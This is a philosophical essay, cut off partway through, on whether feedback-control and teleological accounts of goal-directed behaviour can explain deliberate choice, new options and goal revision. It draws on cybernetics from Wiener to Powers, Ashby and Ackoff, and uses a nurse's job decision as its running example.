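# Whether cybernetic and teleological accounts of goal-directedness can explain deliberate choice and new options

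## The question and its terms

Behaviour is goal-directed if it tends to reach or keep a certain state from different starting points and despite disturbances. Thermostats, homing torpedoes, bacteria swimming towards food and people walking to work all behave this way. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things that developed in the 1940s, explains such behaviour by the mechanism that produces it. Teleological accounts explain it by the end it serves. Both kinds of explanation apply readily to the torpedo, but philosophers and scientists disagree about how much of deliberate choice either can explain. A person choosing deliberately weighs several things she might do, sometimes gives up a goal altogether, and sometimes thinks of an option nobody had suggested to her. The question overlaps with the old dispute about free will, since many people suspect that if physics settles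 a choice in advance, nobody really makes it.

A nurse has two job offers. One hospital is ten minutes from her mother, who is getting frail. The other, in the city, pays much more. She weighs the offers for a week, then writes to both hospitals to propose something neither had offered, a shared post with three days a week at the first and two at the second.

The thermostat in the nurse's flat also pursues a goal. *Goal-directedness*, an entry in the online systems-theory encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, treats the thermostat as the classic simple case. Its setting fixes the preferred temperature, and it counteracts draughts and open windows that push the room away from that temperature. A marble in a bowl also ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, but it gets there without effort, whereas the heating has to intervene. The nurse also counteracts a disturbance when her train to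 the interview doesn't come and she takes a bus. But the thermostat has no second goal to weigh against keeping the room at twenty degrees, it cannot come up with a new option such as shutting the window, and its setting changes only when someone turns the dial.

So there are four questions where there seemed to be one:

- How does an agent pursue a goal it already has?
- How does it select among the options in front of it?
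- How does it come by an option that was not in front of it before?
- How does it revise its goals?

The bus is an example of pursuit, and the week of going back and forth is mostly selection. The shared post is a new option. If the nurse also finds during that week that she no longer cares about paying off the flat by forty, she has revised a goal.

*Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (Ackoff, 1971) drew part of this division in systems theory, ranking systems by whether their behaviour and its outcome are fixed, determined or chosen. A heating system with a thermostat is "state-maintaining" because each event triggers one reaction and the outcome is always the same. An electronic rat that tries one turn after another until it gets out of a maze is "goal-seeking" because it can reach its one outcome by different routes. A computer that plays both tic-tac-toe and checkers pursues different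 goals, but an outside instruction usually determines which. Only a "purposeful" system, such as a human being, can change its goals while conditions stay constant, and so selects ends as well as means.

That ranking covers the pursuit, selection and revision of goals, but it has no place for a system whose stock of possible actions grows. It also describes the top rank without explaining it. A machine that drew a new goal from a hat every hour would also change its goals under constant conditions. If it does not count as purposeful, that must be because drawing from a hat is not *selecting* an end, so we still need an explanation of what selecting is.

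### Deliberation and options

Deliberation is considering several courses of action, and sometimes several goals, to settle what to do. An option is a course of action that an agent treats as available to it. Option generation is the process by which an agent comes to consider a course of action, as distinct from choosing among those it considers.

On this definition, an option can be impossible. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) describes someone who thinks of going to see a painting tomorrow without knowing that the museum will be closed. She has generated an option with zero feasibility. Similarly, if the two hospitals' rules forbid shared posts, the nurse's proposal was still an option from the evening she thought of it. The definition also allows for possibilities that are not options. If the rules allow shared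 posts, one was possible all week, but it was not one of her options for most of that time because she had not yet thought of it.

Kalis and colleagues define options as "representations of candidates for goal-directed action", which makes every option a mental state. Describing options as what an agent *treats* as available is a little looser, and leaves open whether something without a mind could have them. The rest of their analysis applies to the looser description too. The content "move closer to mother" might be a goal, a plan or an option, depending on its role. People have at least some intention to bring about their goals and some commitment to their plans, but no such commitment to an option, because they are still only considering it.

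Most experiments on decision-making leave out option generation. As Kalis and colleagues point out, the experimenter usually supplies the options, often as buttons to press, whereas someone who has missed a train has to think up what to do with the next hour. A theory that fits such experiments perfectly may therefore explain only selection. Kolodny (2013) complains in *Option generation in decision-making research* that defining option generation doesn't explain it either, because a definition identifies the process but we still need a model of how it works.

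The distinction between generating options and selecting among them isn't perfectly sharp. Nobody in the nurse's position lists every physically possible action before evaluating any of them. Kalis and colleagues think that some evaluation probably goes on while options are still forming. That makes the two processes hard to separate in practice, but explaining how the nurse ranks three proposals still doesn't explain why there were three.

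### Three strengths of novelty

"New" can mean several things, and much of the argument about whether mechanisms can produce new options depends on which is meant. An option is *new to the agent* if the agent had not considered it before. It is *new to the designer* if nobody who built or trained the agent had supplied it. It is *new to the description* if it could not be stated in the terms previously used to describe the possibilities.

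The philosopher Margaret Boden drew closely related distinctions for creative ideas. In her example from *Creativity in a Nutshell*, a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to her even though Shakespeare had it first. The shared post is new to the nurse in the same way, because she had not thought of one for herself, though thousands of people may hold such posts.

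Whether an option is new to the designer matters mostly for machines. The idea goes back to Ada Lovelace's remark, quoted in Boden's (1994) *Precis of The creative mind*, that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Nobody built the nurse, but people did train her. If a tutor at nursing school had told her to propose a shared post whenever two hospitals wanted her, the option would be the tutor's, even if she had forgotten the advice and the idea seemed new to her. If no one had told her this, her option is new in this sense too.

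The shared post is new relative to some descriptions of her situation but not others. Suppose someone describes it as a choice among three possibilities: taking the first job, taking the second, or refusing both. The shared post cannot be expressed in those terms. Suppose instead that they describe it using pairs of numbers (*a*, *b*), where *a* is the share of her working week spent at the hospital near her mother, *b* is the share spent at the one in the city, and the two add up to at most 1. The original offers are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the shared post is (0.6, 0.4), which was among the possible pairs from the start.

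Boden makes the same point using sentences as an example. A certain sentence about deckchairs on a mountain may never have been uttered before, but English grammar could always have produced it, so it is merely a first occurrence. A radically original idea is one that the existing set of generative rules could *not* have produced. Calling an idea original in this sense therefore always involves reference, explicit or implicit, to a particular set of rules.

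An account can therefore explain one strength of novelty and fail to explain another. A program that searches every division of the working week would find (0.6, 0.4), which could explain how an option new to the agent turns up. It might even satisfy Lovelace, if its programmer had written only the general rule and never thought of that split. But it would not explain how anyone came to see a job as divisible. Conversely, an argument that no procedure could have derived the shared post from the three-item list might be sound and still not explain how the idea occurred to the nurse that evening.

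### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, this requires that the world have a well-defined state at each moment, that the laws hold everywhere and always, and that the state and the laws together logically entail everything that follows.

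The reference to the *complete* state matters. The alarming claim is that the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature, neither of which the nurse had any influence over, together entail that she would send her letter. Her worry about her mother led her to favour one job, but that does not threaten anyone's freedom, since a worry of that kind looks like a good reason.

People often confuse determinism with predictability, partly because Laplace, in the early nineteenth century, illustrated determinism with an intelligence that knows every force and position and so foresees the whole future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two are "simply not logically connected at all" for finite beings inside the world. For example, the equations astronomers use for the planets are deterministic, but Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, reports that the planets'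 motion is chaotic, which rules out accurate prediction beyond a few tens of millions of years. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. An error in the Earth's orbit multiplies by about 2.7 roughly every five million years, and *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) reports that one centimetre of uncertainty about position grows to roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun within 90 to 150 million years. *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008) calculates that predicting the Earth's position to within 150 metres 500 million years ahead would require knowing its current position to about 10<sup>-42</sup> metres, which is some 10<sup>27</sup> times smaller than a proton.

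We can also make accurate predictions about things that may not be determined. Physicists know the half-life of radium very precisely, although on the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics nothing determines when any single atom will decay. So whether anyone, including her mother, could have predicted the nurse's letter is no evidence of whether it was determined.

Fatalism is the view that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. If the nurse is fated to end up near her mother, she will end up there even if she takes the city job, perhaps because the city hospital burns down and she moves back. Determinism does not imply this. In a deterministic world, her week of deliberation may be among the causes of where she ends up, and deliberating differently might have led to a different outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for freedom.

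Philosophers disagree about whether a deterministic world can contain objective chances. Some hold that it cannot, because everything that happens was certain to happen given the past. Others hold that it can. If laws of nature are at bottom summaries of the patterns in events, then exceptionless laws and statistical ones might both be true of the same world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A coin toss shows the appeal of this idea. If the starting conditions are controlled tightly enough, the coin lands the same way every time, yet "one in two" is still a true and useful description of ordinary tosses. Determinism is therefore a different thesis from the absence of chance, even if it turns out to imply it.

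Nobody knows whether determinism is true. Quantum mechanics does not settle the question, despite its reputation for having refuted determinism. Its central equation is deterministic, and physicists have both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations of the theory.

### Whether choice is free, and whether an account explains it

Two people could agree on every detail of how the nurse reached her decision and still disagree about whether she was free. "Free will" is the traditional name for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) calls "a significant kind of control over one's actions", and they would be disagreeing about what that control requires. An account *explains* her choice if it shows how she came to have these options and to settle on one.

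An answer to either question can leave the other open. The Stoic Chrysippus held that an action is up to you when it comes about through your own choice and your perception of the options before you, even if prior causes determined all of it. This answers the question about freedom but takes the options as given. Epicurus supposed that atoms occasionally swerve from their paths. Many readers think he based free will on this swerve, though scholars dispute this, and no one knows in detail how he thought it would work. Even if an atom did swerve in the nurse's head that evening, we would still want to know why she thought of a shared post and not of emigrating. Conversely, even if we had a complete and correct psychology of deliberation, people who think that freedom requires an open future would still ask whether hers had been open.

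The main positions answer different parts of this. In a sentence each:

- On the cybernetic view, goal pursuit is control by negative feedback, in which a system measures the gap between its present state and a target and acts to reduce it; Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, restates a goal as a condition to which an active system keeps returning, with no need for conscious intention.
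- On the teleological view, the end that a piece of behaviour serves explains why it occurs, whether natural selection, learning or a designer gave it that end.
- Theorists of practical reasoning hold that a choice is explained by the agent's reasons, and many of them add that those reasons must cause the action in the right way.
- Compatibilists hold that free choice can exist even if determinism is true.
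- Libertarians, in the sense that belongs to this debate and not to politics, hold that free choice exists and requires that determinism be false.
- Zwick (2015), in *Freedom as a Natural Phenomenon*, argues that freedom comes in degrees and needs either a mixture of determination and randomness or a deterministic system on the border of chaos.
- Others argue that no one can compute or list new possibilities in advance, because no earlier description of the world contains them.

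## Purpose as control by feedback

People built machines that hold a quantity steady long before anyone had a general theory of them. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of such devices, starts with Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. His water clock kept the water in one vessel at a constant level, much as a float and valve do in a toilet cistern. James Watt's governor of 1788 kept the speed of a steam engine steady. When the engine ran too fast, two spinning weights flew outwards and reduced the flow of steam, and when it slowed, they dropped and let more through.

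The general theory came out of work on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one. He and Bigelow then wrote a seven-page paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and cybernetics grew largely out of it.

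### Sorting behaviour from the outside

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, study an object only through what goes into it and what comes out. They ignore its internal structure, so a machine and an animal that do the same thing get the same description. "Behaviour", for them, is any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings. That covers almost everything, and they narrow it in four steps:

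- Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for what it does, and otherwise *passive*. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only steers by energy that stays in the air around it.
- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event.
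- Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if signals from the goal correct it while it is under way. A frog striking at a fly gets no such signals, because the strike is over before news of the fly could travel from its eye to its muscles. A homing torpedo does get them.
- Teleological behaviour is *predictive* if it aims at where the goal is going to be. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards the place the mouse will have reached. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two forecasts, one for the target and one for the stone, and a bow and arrow takes more.

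Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the words "may be interpreted" are vague, but they still think the distinction between purposeful and purposeless behavior excludes some machines. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands are not moving toward any final condition. Someone can aim a gun at a target or fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how a gun works. A target-seeking torpedo is different because the target's position steers it.

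"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that humans may differ from other mammals partly because they can make higher-order predictions. This is as close as its classification of behavior comes to deliberation, but an animal can predict without deliberating. A cat could predict a mouse's path perfectly without considering whether to chase it.

### A loop in numbers

The target state of a negative feedback loop is its reference value. If *x* is the present state, *g* the reference value and *k* the strength of the correction, the simplest loop is

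*x*(next) = *x* + *k*(*g* − *x*)

Suppose a room is at 10 degrees, the reference value is 20, and the system can both heat and cool. At each step, the system corrects by half of the gap if *k* = 0.5 and by two and a half times the gap if *k* = 2.5.

| Step | Temperature, *k* = 0.5 | Temperature, *k* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 35 |
| 2 | 17.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 53.75 |
| 4 | 19.375 | −30.625 |

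Both systems have the same goal and measure the gap correctly, but they differ in *k*. Each step multiplies the gap by 1 − *k*. A *k* of 0.5 halves the gap, while a *k* of 2.5 multiplies it by −1.5, so the room overshoots every time and the gap grows by half. Any *k* between 0 and 2 eventually brings the room to 20, and *k* = 1 does it in one step. At exactly 2, the temperature swings between 10 and 30 forever.

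When a room keeps losing heat, a weak correction leaves it further below its target. Suppose an open window takes one degree out of the room at every step. With *k* = 0.5 the temperature settles at 18, where correcting half of the remaining two-degree gap replaces the degree lost. With *k* = 1 it settles at 19. Stronger correction holds the room closer to its target but brings it nearer to the point where its temperature starts to swing.

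In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, William Powers (1978) derived the same limits for loops whose output takes time to change. In his model, the output moves only a fraction of the way towards its newly calculated value at each step. The loop begins to oscillate endlessly when that fraction is twice the one that settles it fastest, just as 2 is twice 1 above. People in his experiments used a handle to hold a drifting line of light still on a screen. They corrected so strongly that the effect of any error came back round the loop at least thirty times larger and in the opposite direction. In the model, a loop that returns errors thirty times larger settles fastest if the output moves 1/31 of the way at each step, and cannot settle if it moves more than 2/31, or about 6 per cent.

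The case of *k* = 2.5 has a clinical counterpart. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a patient with a diseased cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, who is asked to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth. At rest he shows no obvious disorder, but as the glass approaches his mouth, his hand swings in wider and wider arcs until the water spills. They compare this with a light-seeking machine that overshoots its target further at each turn, and "venture to suggest" that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The analogy is thin evidence about a brain region, but the case does separate having a goal from controlling the movement toward it, which healthy people always do together. The patient has decided to drink and knows where his mouth is, so in terms of the equation, the fault is in his *k* rather than his *g*.

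### Purpose and determinism

According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends or purposes of things. By 1943 it had a bad reputation, because critics thought it required causes that come after their effects. On that view, the nurse's arrival at her interview at ten o'clock would have to cause her to catch a bus at nine.

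A feedback loop does not need a future state to cause a present one. If the dial is set to 20 and the thermometer reads 10, the current difference between them drives the heating. Even if the boiler breaks down and the room never reaches 20, this difference still explains what the heating did while it worked. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore keep the word "teleology" but drop the backward cause. In their restricted sense, teleology "is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology". The equation above supports this, since the starting temperature, *g* and *k* together determine every later temperature.

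*The Engineering of Purpose* credits them with showing that purpose involves present causes that act in a circle, but they put causality beyond the scope of their essay and called purposefulness "quite independent" of it. On either reading, they showed that a deterministic system can pursue a goal, but not that it can choose one, since nothing in the loop chooses the goal *g*.

### The exchange of 1950

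Seven years later, a single issue of *Philosophy of Science* (1950) carried the philosopher Richard Taylor's attack on the paper, followed by a reply and a rejoinder. *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) points out that if behaviour is any change in relation to the surroundings, then a static object behaves whenever the things around it move. On this definition, for example, a lamp-post behaves when a tram goes by.

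He also noticed that the definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the paper uses once and never defines. He took it in its ordinary sense of standing in some mutual relation. The definition then excludes very little, since anything that comes to rest ends up in some relation to something. His more serious complaint was that nobody can pick out a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The torpedo ends up touching a ship, but it also ends up at a certain depth and under a certain cloud. Perhaps we call the ship its goal only because the navy wanted to hit the ship.

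In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Richard Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper but offered no conception of purpose of his own. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. Either car would turn to follow the man if he crossed the road, but would not turn to follow a cloud. This partly answers the complaint about the torpedo, because an observer can find out what the car is following without asking what its makers wanted.

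In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted the rebuke and offered an account of purpose. On this account, an agent behaves purposively when it desires some future state of affairs, believes that a certain behaviour will help bring it about, and behaves that way because of the desire and the belief. The belief can be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that an agent need not watch its own behaviour to discover its purpose. He also thought the cybernetic thesis was not new, because the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed a virtually identical one in 1917, including the example of the thermostat.

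The two sides were largely explaining different things. During the chase, the same analysis of steering fits both cars. If the man turns round and the driver recognises his brother, the driver may well brake, but the mechanism will not unless someone has equipped it to do so. Beliefs and desires explain that sort of change much better than an analysis of steering does. However, the rejoinder does not explain what beliefs and desires are made of, and a cybernetician could hope to build both out of feedback loops. Hans Jonas later objected that this hope was misplaced because a feedback machine has no concerns of its own.

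### Missing goals and surplus goals

At the end of the 1950s the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further difficulties. One is the problem of the missing goal object. The 1943 definition treats a goal as a relation to another object, and requires signals from the goal to direct the behaviour at some time. But a cat may crouch for an hour in front of a hole whose mouse died last week. The cat is trying to catch a mouse, yet there is no mouse for it to be correlated with or to get signals from. The same problem arises with people who searched for the fountain of youth, since there was no such fountain.

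The best cybernetic reply places the goal inside the system. Powers blames some of the confusion on a diagram of Wiener's that a generation of psychologists misread. They took an arrow marked "input", which enters the loop from outside, for a stimulus, when it is the reference value. Engineers draw it coming from outside because a customer will set it with a dial, whereas in an animal, processes inside the organism set it. Powers writes, "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose". On this account, the cat has an internal signal corresponding to a caught mouse, and the mismatch between that signal and its present perception keeps it at the hole whether or not a mouse is inside.

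I think this reply succeeds for the cat, though it has a price.

 

An outside observer can no longer identify the goal from the relation between the animal and its surroundings, so claims about internal structure must replace the method of Rosenblueth and colleagues. The account must also explain why the internal signal represents a mouse rather than anything small, warm and quick.

Scheffler's other difficulty is the problem of multiple goals. When a cat catches a mouse, it also ends up nearer the skirting board and picks up the mouse's fleas. The same movements have all these results, so on this definition the cat seems to have far too many goals.

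Powers's practical answer is what he calls the test for the controlled quantity. The experimenter guesses what the system is controlling, disturbs it, and compares the result with what would physically happen if the system did not resist. *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), a collection of his papers, gives the example of a soldier standing at attention with his arm straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram would lift a limp arm by about 30 degrees. The soldier's arm moves by one degree, so he is probably controlling its position.

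Powers also tried the test on people with several possible goals. In one experiment, a person watched four short lines of light, each drifting up and down under its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four, pushing the first and third one way and the second and fourth the other. Powers asked the person to pick any one line and hold it steady. He then compared how much each line moved with how much it would have moved if the handle and the disturbance had been unrelated. On his scale, a score near zero means no control and a large negative score means strong control. The chosen line typically scored between −4 and −9, while the others scored close to zero in ten-minute runs. Covering the chosen line with cardboard destroyed the control, but covering the others made no difference.

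So an observer can find out which of several goals a person has by disturbing each in turn, as long as the observer can disturb each one without disturbing the others. Within that limit, the test answers Scheffler well. In these experiments, the movements of the handle correlated almost perfectly with a disturbance that the person could not see, and hardly at all with the position of the line that the person was watching. A psychologist who used these correlations to find the stimulus that caused the movements would have wrongly ruled out the line's position, a mistake the test avoids.

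### Where the reference value comes from

Powers then asked his subjects to hold constant some aspect of the display other than the position of a single line. Most were baffled, and some remained so until he gave broad hints. Eventually they saw that they could keep two lines level with each other, or three in a row. A person could control at least sixteen things with the handle, though only one at a time, and the apparatus did not determine which. Powers concluded, "What the person attends to becomes the controlled aspect of the display." This places the choice in attention, but it does not explain how the person made it, or how anyone came to notice that two lines could be kept level.

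The 1943 paper also leaves choice unexplained. It says that when we decide to drink from a glass, we do not command particular muscles to contract in a particular order. We select a purpose, "merely trip the purpose", and the movement follows automatically. On this view, an experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain does not reproduce a voluntary action, because he sets off the movement without the purpose. But the paper does not explain how we select a purpose, or what trips it in ordinary action.

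Powers fills part of the gap with a hierarchy of loops. Suppose an officer orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. If someone briefly pushes the soldier's arm, it still springs back, so he is still controlling its position. But over several seconds the arm moves steadily to follow the helicopter, and the loop that holds it in place does not resist. This is because a second loop controls the angle between the arm and the line of sight. As the helicopter moves, the second loop keeps changing the reference value of the arm-position loop instead of driving the muscles directly.

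In Powers's hierarchy, the levels above a goal explain why someone pursues it, and the levels below explain how. The soldier raises his arm in order to point, and he points, perhaps, in order to obey. Each level therefore accounts for the goals of the level below, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had not explained. But Powers concedes that the question of where reference values ultimately come from "has simply been pushed up a level".

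A hierarchy can even do something that resembles weighing. Let *x* be the share of the nurse's week that she spends at the hospital near her mother. Suppose one higher loop, concerned with her mother, has a reference value of 1 and a strength of 0.3, and another, concerned with money, has a reference value of 0 and a strength of 0.2. If both act on *x*, then

*x*(next) = *x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) + 0.2(0 − *x*)

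and *x* settles at 0.6, which is three days out of five. Neither loop reaches its own target, and the result is the shared post. But somebody first had to see the job as divisible, and somebody also had to supply the 0.3 and the 0.2. When the nurse lies awake wondering how much the money really matters to her, she is trying to settle those numbers.

Powers puts certain biologically important quantities at the top of the hierarchy. An organism inherits reference values for these quantities as conditions of its survival. If the quantities stay away from their reference values, the error drives a process he calls reorganisation, which changes the structure of the lower loops. A hungry animal, for example, may acquire new control systems that get it food. He thinks the inherited values in humans probably cover much more than food and water, and he does not rule out even self-actualisation.

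In this scheme, the output of a higher loop fills the role of choice in ordinary cases, and reorganisation does so when the existing loops fail. The agent does not choose the highest reference values, nor does it choose that departures from them cause reorganisation. Powers makes the same point when he calls organisms self-determined "at every level of organization except the highest level".

In a letter to *Science*, reprinted in *Living Control Systems*, the psychologist Hayne Reese argued that "self-determined" in this sense "has no implication of free will". He reasoned that the reference value and the sensed input determine the error, and the error determines the response, so any variety in self-determination has to come from the reference values, whose highest source is biological. Reese was right that the model does not imply free will. But it does not rule out free will either, unless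 free choice requires that an agent's most basic goals come only from the agent. Many compatibilists would deny that free choice requires this.

### Ashby's homeostat

Reorganisation requires a way to find a better structure. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby had already built a machine, the homeostat, that did this by chance. As Jeffrey Goldstein describes it in his introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), the homeostat had a small number of essential variables, comparable to an animal's body temperature, that had to stay within certain limits. While they did, its internal connections stayed the same. If a change in the environment pushed a variable outside its limits, a higher level of the machine reset the connections at random. If the new connections brought the variables back within their limits, the machine kept those connections.

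For example, suppose the loop with *k* = 2.5 has to keep the temperature between 0 and 40 degrees. The temperature goes from 10 to 35 and then to −2.5, which is outside the limits, so a switch picks a new *k* at random. If it picks 3, the swings continue and the switch picks again. If it picks 0.5, the temperature settles near 20 and the switch stops. Nobody has programmed the right strength of correction into the machine, and its only representation of "right" is the two limits.

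Ashby's machine had four interconnected units, each with a stepping switch of 25 positions, which gave 25<sup>4</sup> = 390,625 combinations of settings. That number is manageable if a fair proportion of the combinations are stable, but the method scales badly. Ten such units would have about 95 trillion combinations, and trying them all at one per second would take about three million years.

Random switching plays the part of choice in the homeostat, and the result survives only if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. The machine's builder sets those limits, or natural selection does in the case of an animal. Ashby denied that any machine or organism could change its own organisation, and he traced all of the homeostat's adaptive novelty to the randomising at its upper level. He did not consider this source of novelty trivial, and he argued that chance combined with selection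 could produce a machine that outplayed its designer at chess.

The homeostat also can test a setting only by adopting it. If the nurse worked this way, she would take the city job, find herself miserable, and switch to other arrangements at random until the misery stopped. People do sometimes act like this. But during her week of deliberation she rejected several arrangements without trying them, so she needed some way of representing how they would turn out, which a homeostat lacks.

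### Changing goals under constant conditions

A system has not selected its goal if that goal is an inherited reference value or a limit set by its builder. Ackoff's purposeful systems can change their goals under constant conditions, unlike goal-seeking systems such as the electronic rat. He and Fred Emery developed the idea at length in their book *On Purposeful Systems*. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) quotes their suspicion that the lack of recent debate about teleology was "scholarly collusion in agreeing not to raise embarrassing questions".

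Ackoff defines a purposeful system's preferences among possible outcomes by imagining that it could obtain any of them with certainty. The relative value of each outcome is the probability that the system would then produce it. If the nurse could have either job for certain and would take the one near her mother in seven cases out of ten, that job's relative value for her is 0.7.

This makes preference measurable, but it does not exclude the machine that draws its goals from a hat. If seven slips in ten read "near mother", the machine has, by this measure, the same preferences as the nurse. Ackoff and Emery's stand-in for choice is a capacity they use to classify systems, and they leave open what mechanism might produce it.

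A deterministic system can be purposeful by Ackoff's definition, even though the definition requires that it be able to change its goals under "constant conditions". If everything about such a system and its surroundings stays the same, it cannot act differently on two occasions. But Ackoff defines the state of a system as the set of its *relevant* properties, and which properties are relevant depends on the purpose of the research. Two mornings may be the same in every respect that a psychologist records and still differ in the nurse's brain. A deterministic system can therefore meet the definition if the differences that lead it to change its goals are ones the researcher's description leaves out.

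Ackoff places ideals above ordinary goals. A system can approach an ideal without limit but never reach it. One of his examples, from science, is observation without error. A system that seeks an ideal replaces each goal it attains with one closer to its conception of perfection. This explains quite well why someone adopts a particular goal next, because the ideal serves as a reference value at the top of the hierarchy. Ackoff's purposeful systems are free to choose their ends, so they can also choose their ideals, whereas an organism does not choose the reference values it inherits. His definitions provide no basis for a person to choose between two ideals. Heinz von Foerster, another cybernetician, thought that such questions are ours to decide precisely because no procedure decides them.

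## Explaining behaviour by what it is for

A rat that has learned to run through a maze to a box of food will swim to the box if the maze is flooded. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* takes this example from Gerd Sommerhoff, who concluded that psychologists who list an animal's "responses" are really listing its goals. The explanation that the rat moves in order to reach the food fits both the running and the swimming, even though swimming may never have brought this rat food before.

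Philosophers disagree about what makes a teleological explanation like this one true, and the swimming rat is a hard case for some of their accounts. First-time actions also matter for deliberate choice, because people who deliberate often do something they have never done before, as the nurse did when she proposed a shared post.

### Plasticity and persistence

Richard Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) treated goal-directedness as a matter of what he called plasticity, the range of circumstances under which a system would reach its goal. Suppose that on the morning of the nurse's interview the train and the bus may each run or not, which gives four possible mornings. The nurse takes the bus if there is no train, so she arrives on three of them. A colleague who does not know about the bus arrives on only two, so by this measure the nurse's behaviour is more plastic.

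The philosopher Ernest Nagel added persistence, which a system has if it makes internal adjustments that keep it on course when something disturbs it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives Nagel's standard example of the human body keeping its blood at about 90 per cent water. Nagel also required that the disturbance and the correction be able to vary independently, which excludes the marble in the bowl. The marble's distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back, whereas a given shortage of water in the blood is compatible with many different states of the kidneys, and only working kidneys respond in the right way.

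Plasticity concerns what a system *would* do, so it easily covers actions done for the first time. The nurse's behaviour was plastic before she had taken a bus, provided she would have taken one. But this does not explain how she came to think of the bus, and the count of mornings depends on a list of circumstances that someone has already drawn up.

Persistence fits deliberation less well. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal fleetingly or give it up. If the nurse stops caring about paying off her flat by forty, she will no longer make up for months when she saved too little. Judged by persistence, she has become less goal-directed, though she may have thought harder about her goals that month than ever. Okasha suggests that we count human action as goal-directed because the agent has the goal in mind, not because the action resembles the regulation of body temperature.

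### Doing what the goal requires

Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor of the 1950 exchange) argued in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that behaviour is purposive if it follows laws about what a goal requires. Bennett restates the central idea in *Cognitive ethology*. An animal may be built and situated so that if it does *A* soon, it will reach *G* shortly afterwards. Under a teleological law, whenever this is true of an action *A*, the animal does *A*.

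The law holds for any action that would lead to the goal, including one the animal has never performed. Running will get the rat from the entrance to the food when the maze is dry, and swimming will when it is flooded. The same law therefore covers both actions, even if the rat has never swum to the food before.

Even infants seem to reason about goals in this way. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) reports experiments in which nine-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large one. When the situation changed, the infants could infer a new action from the circle's apparent goal. The paper argues that infants reason this way before they explain actions by beliefs and desires. But the circle was an animation and had no goal, so the experiments are evidence of how observers predict behaviour, not of what produces it.

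The law as it stands is false of the nurse. All week, writing to both hospitals would have got her a shared post, but she neither wanted one nor wrote until she thought of the idea. The law therefore needs to be amended so that an agent does *A* when it somehow *registers* that *A* would lead to *G*. The amended law can explain why she wrote the letter once she had the idea, but not why the idea came to her.

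Taylor also held that the teleological laws of really purposive behaviour are basic, meaning that they do not follow from laws of mechanism. The thermostat is a poor candidate for such behaviour. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, considers the statement that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. We can instead say that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and then explain the switch without mentioning a goal.

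The rat's goal is harder to replace, because a generalisation about running does not cover swimming. This supports a modest version of Taylor's claim. Each of the rat's movements may have a complete mechanical explanation, but it is hard to see what all the things the rat would do have in common without mentioning the food. This modest claim is compatible with determinism. His stronger claim, that no mechanical laws lie underneath, is a conjecture about how nervous systems work. The rat's behaviour gives it little support, because a mechanism that stored the food's location and steered whatever movement was available towards it would produce the swim as well as the run.

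### Wright's two conditions

Larry Wright modelled his analysis on Taylor's but was more conciliatory towards ordinary science. In the abstract of his 1972 article, which PhilArchive reproduces, he insists that teleological explanations require nothing new in method. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, states the analysis as two conditions. Behaviour *B* occurs for the sake of goal *G* just in case:

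1. *B* tends to bring about *G*; and
2. *B* occurs *because* it tends to bring about *G*.

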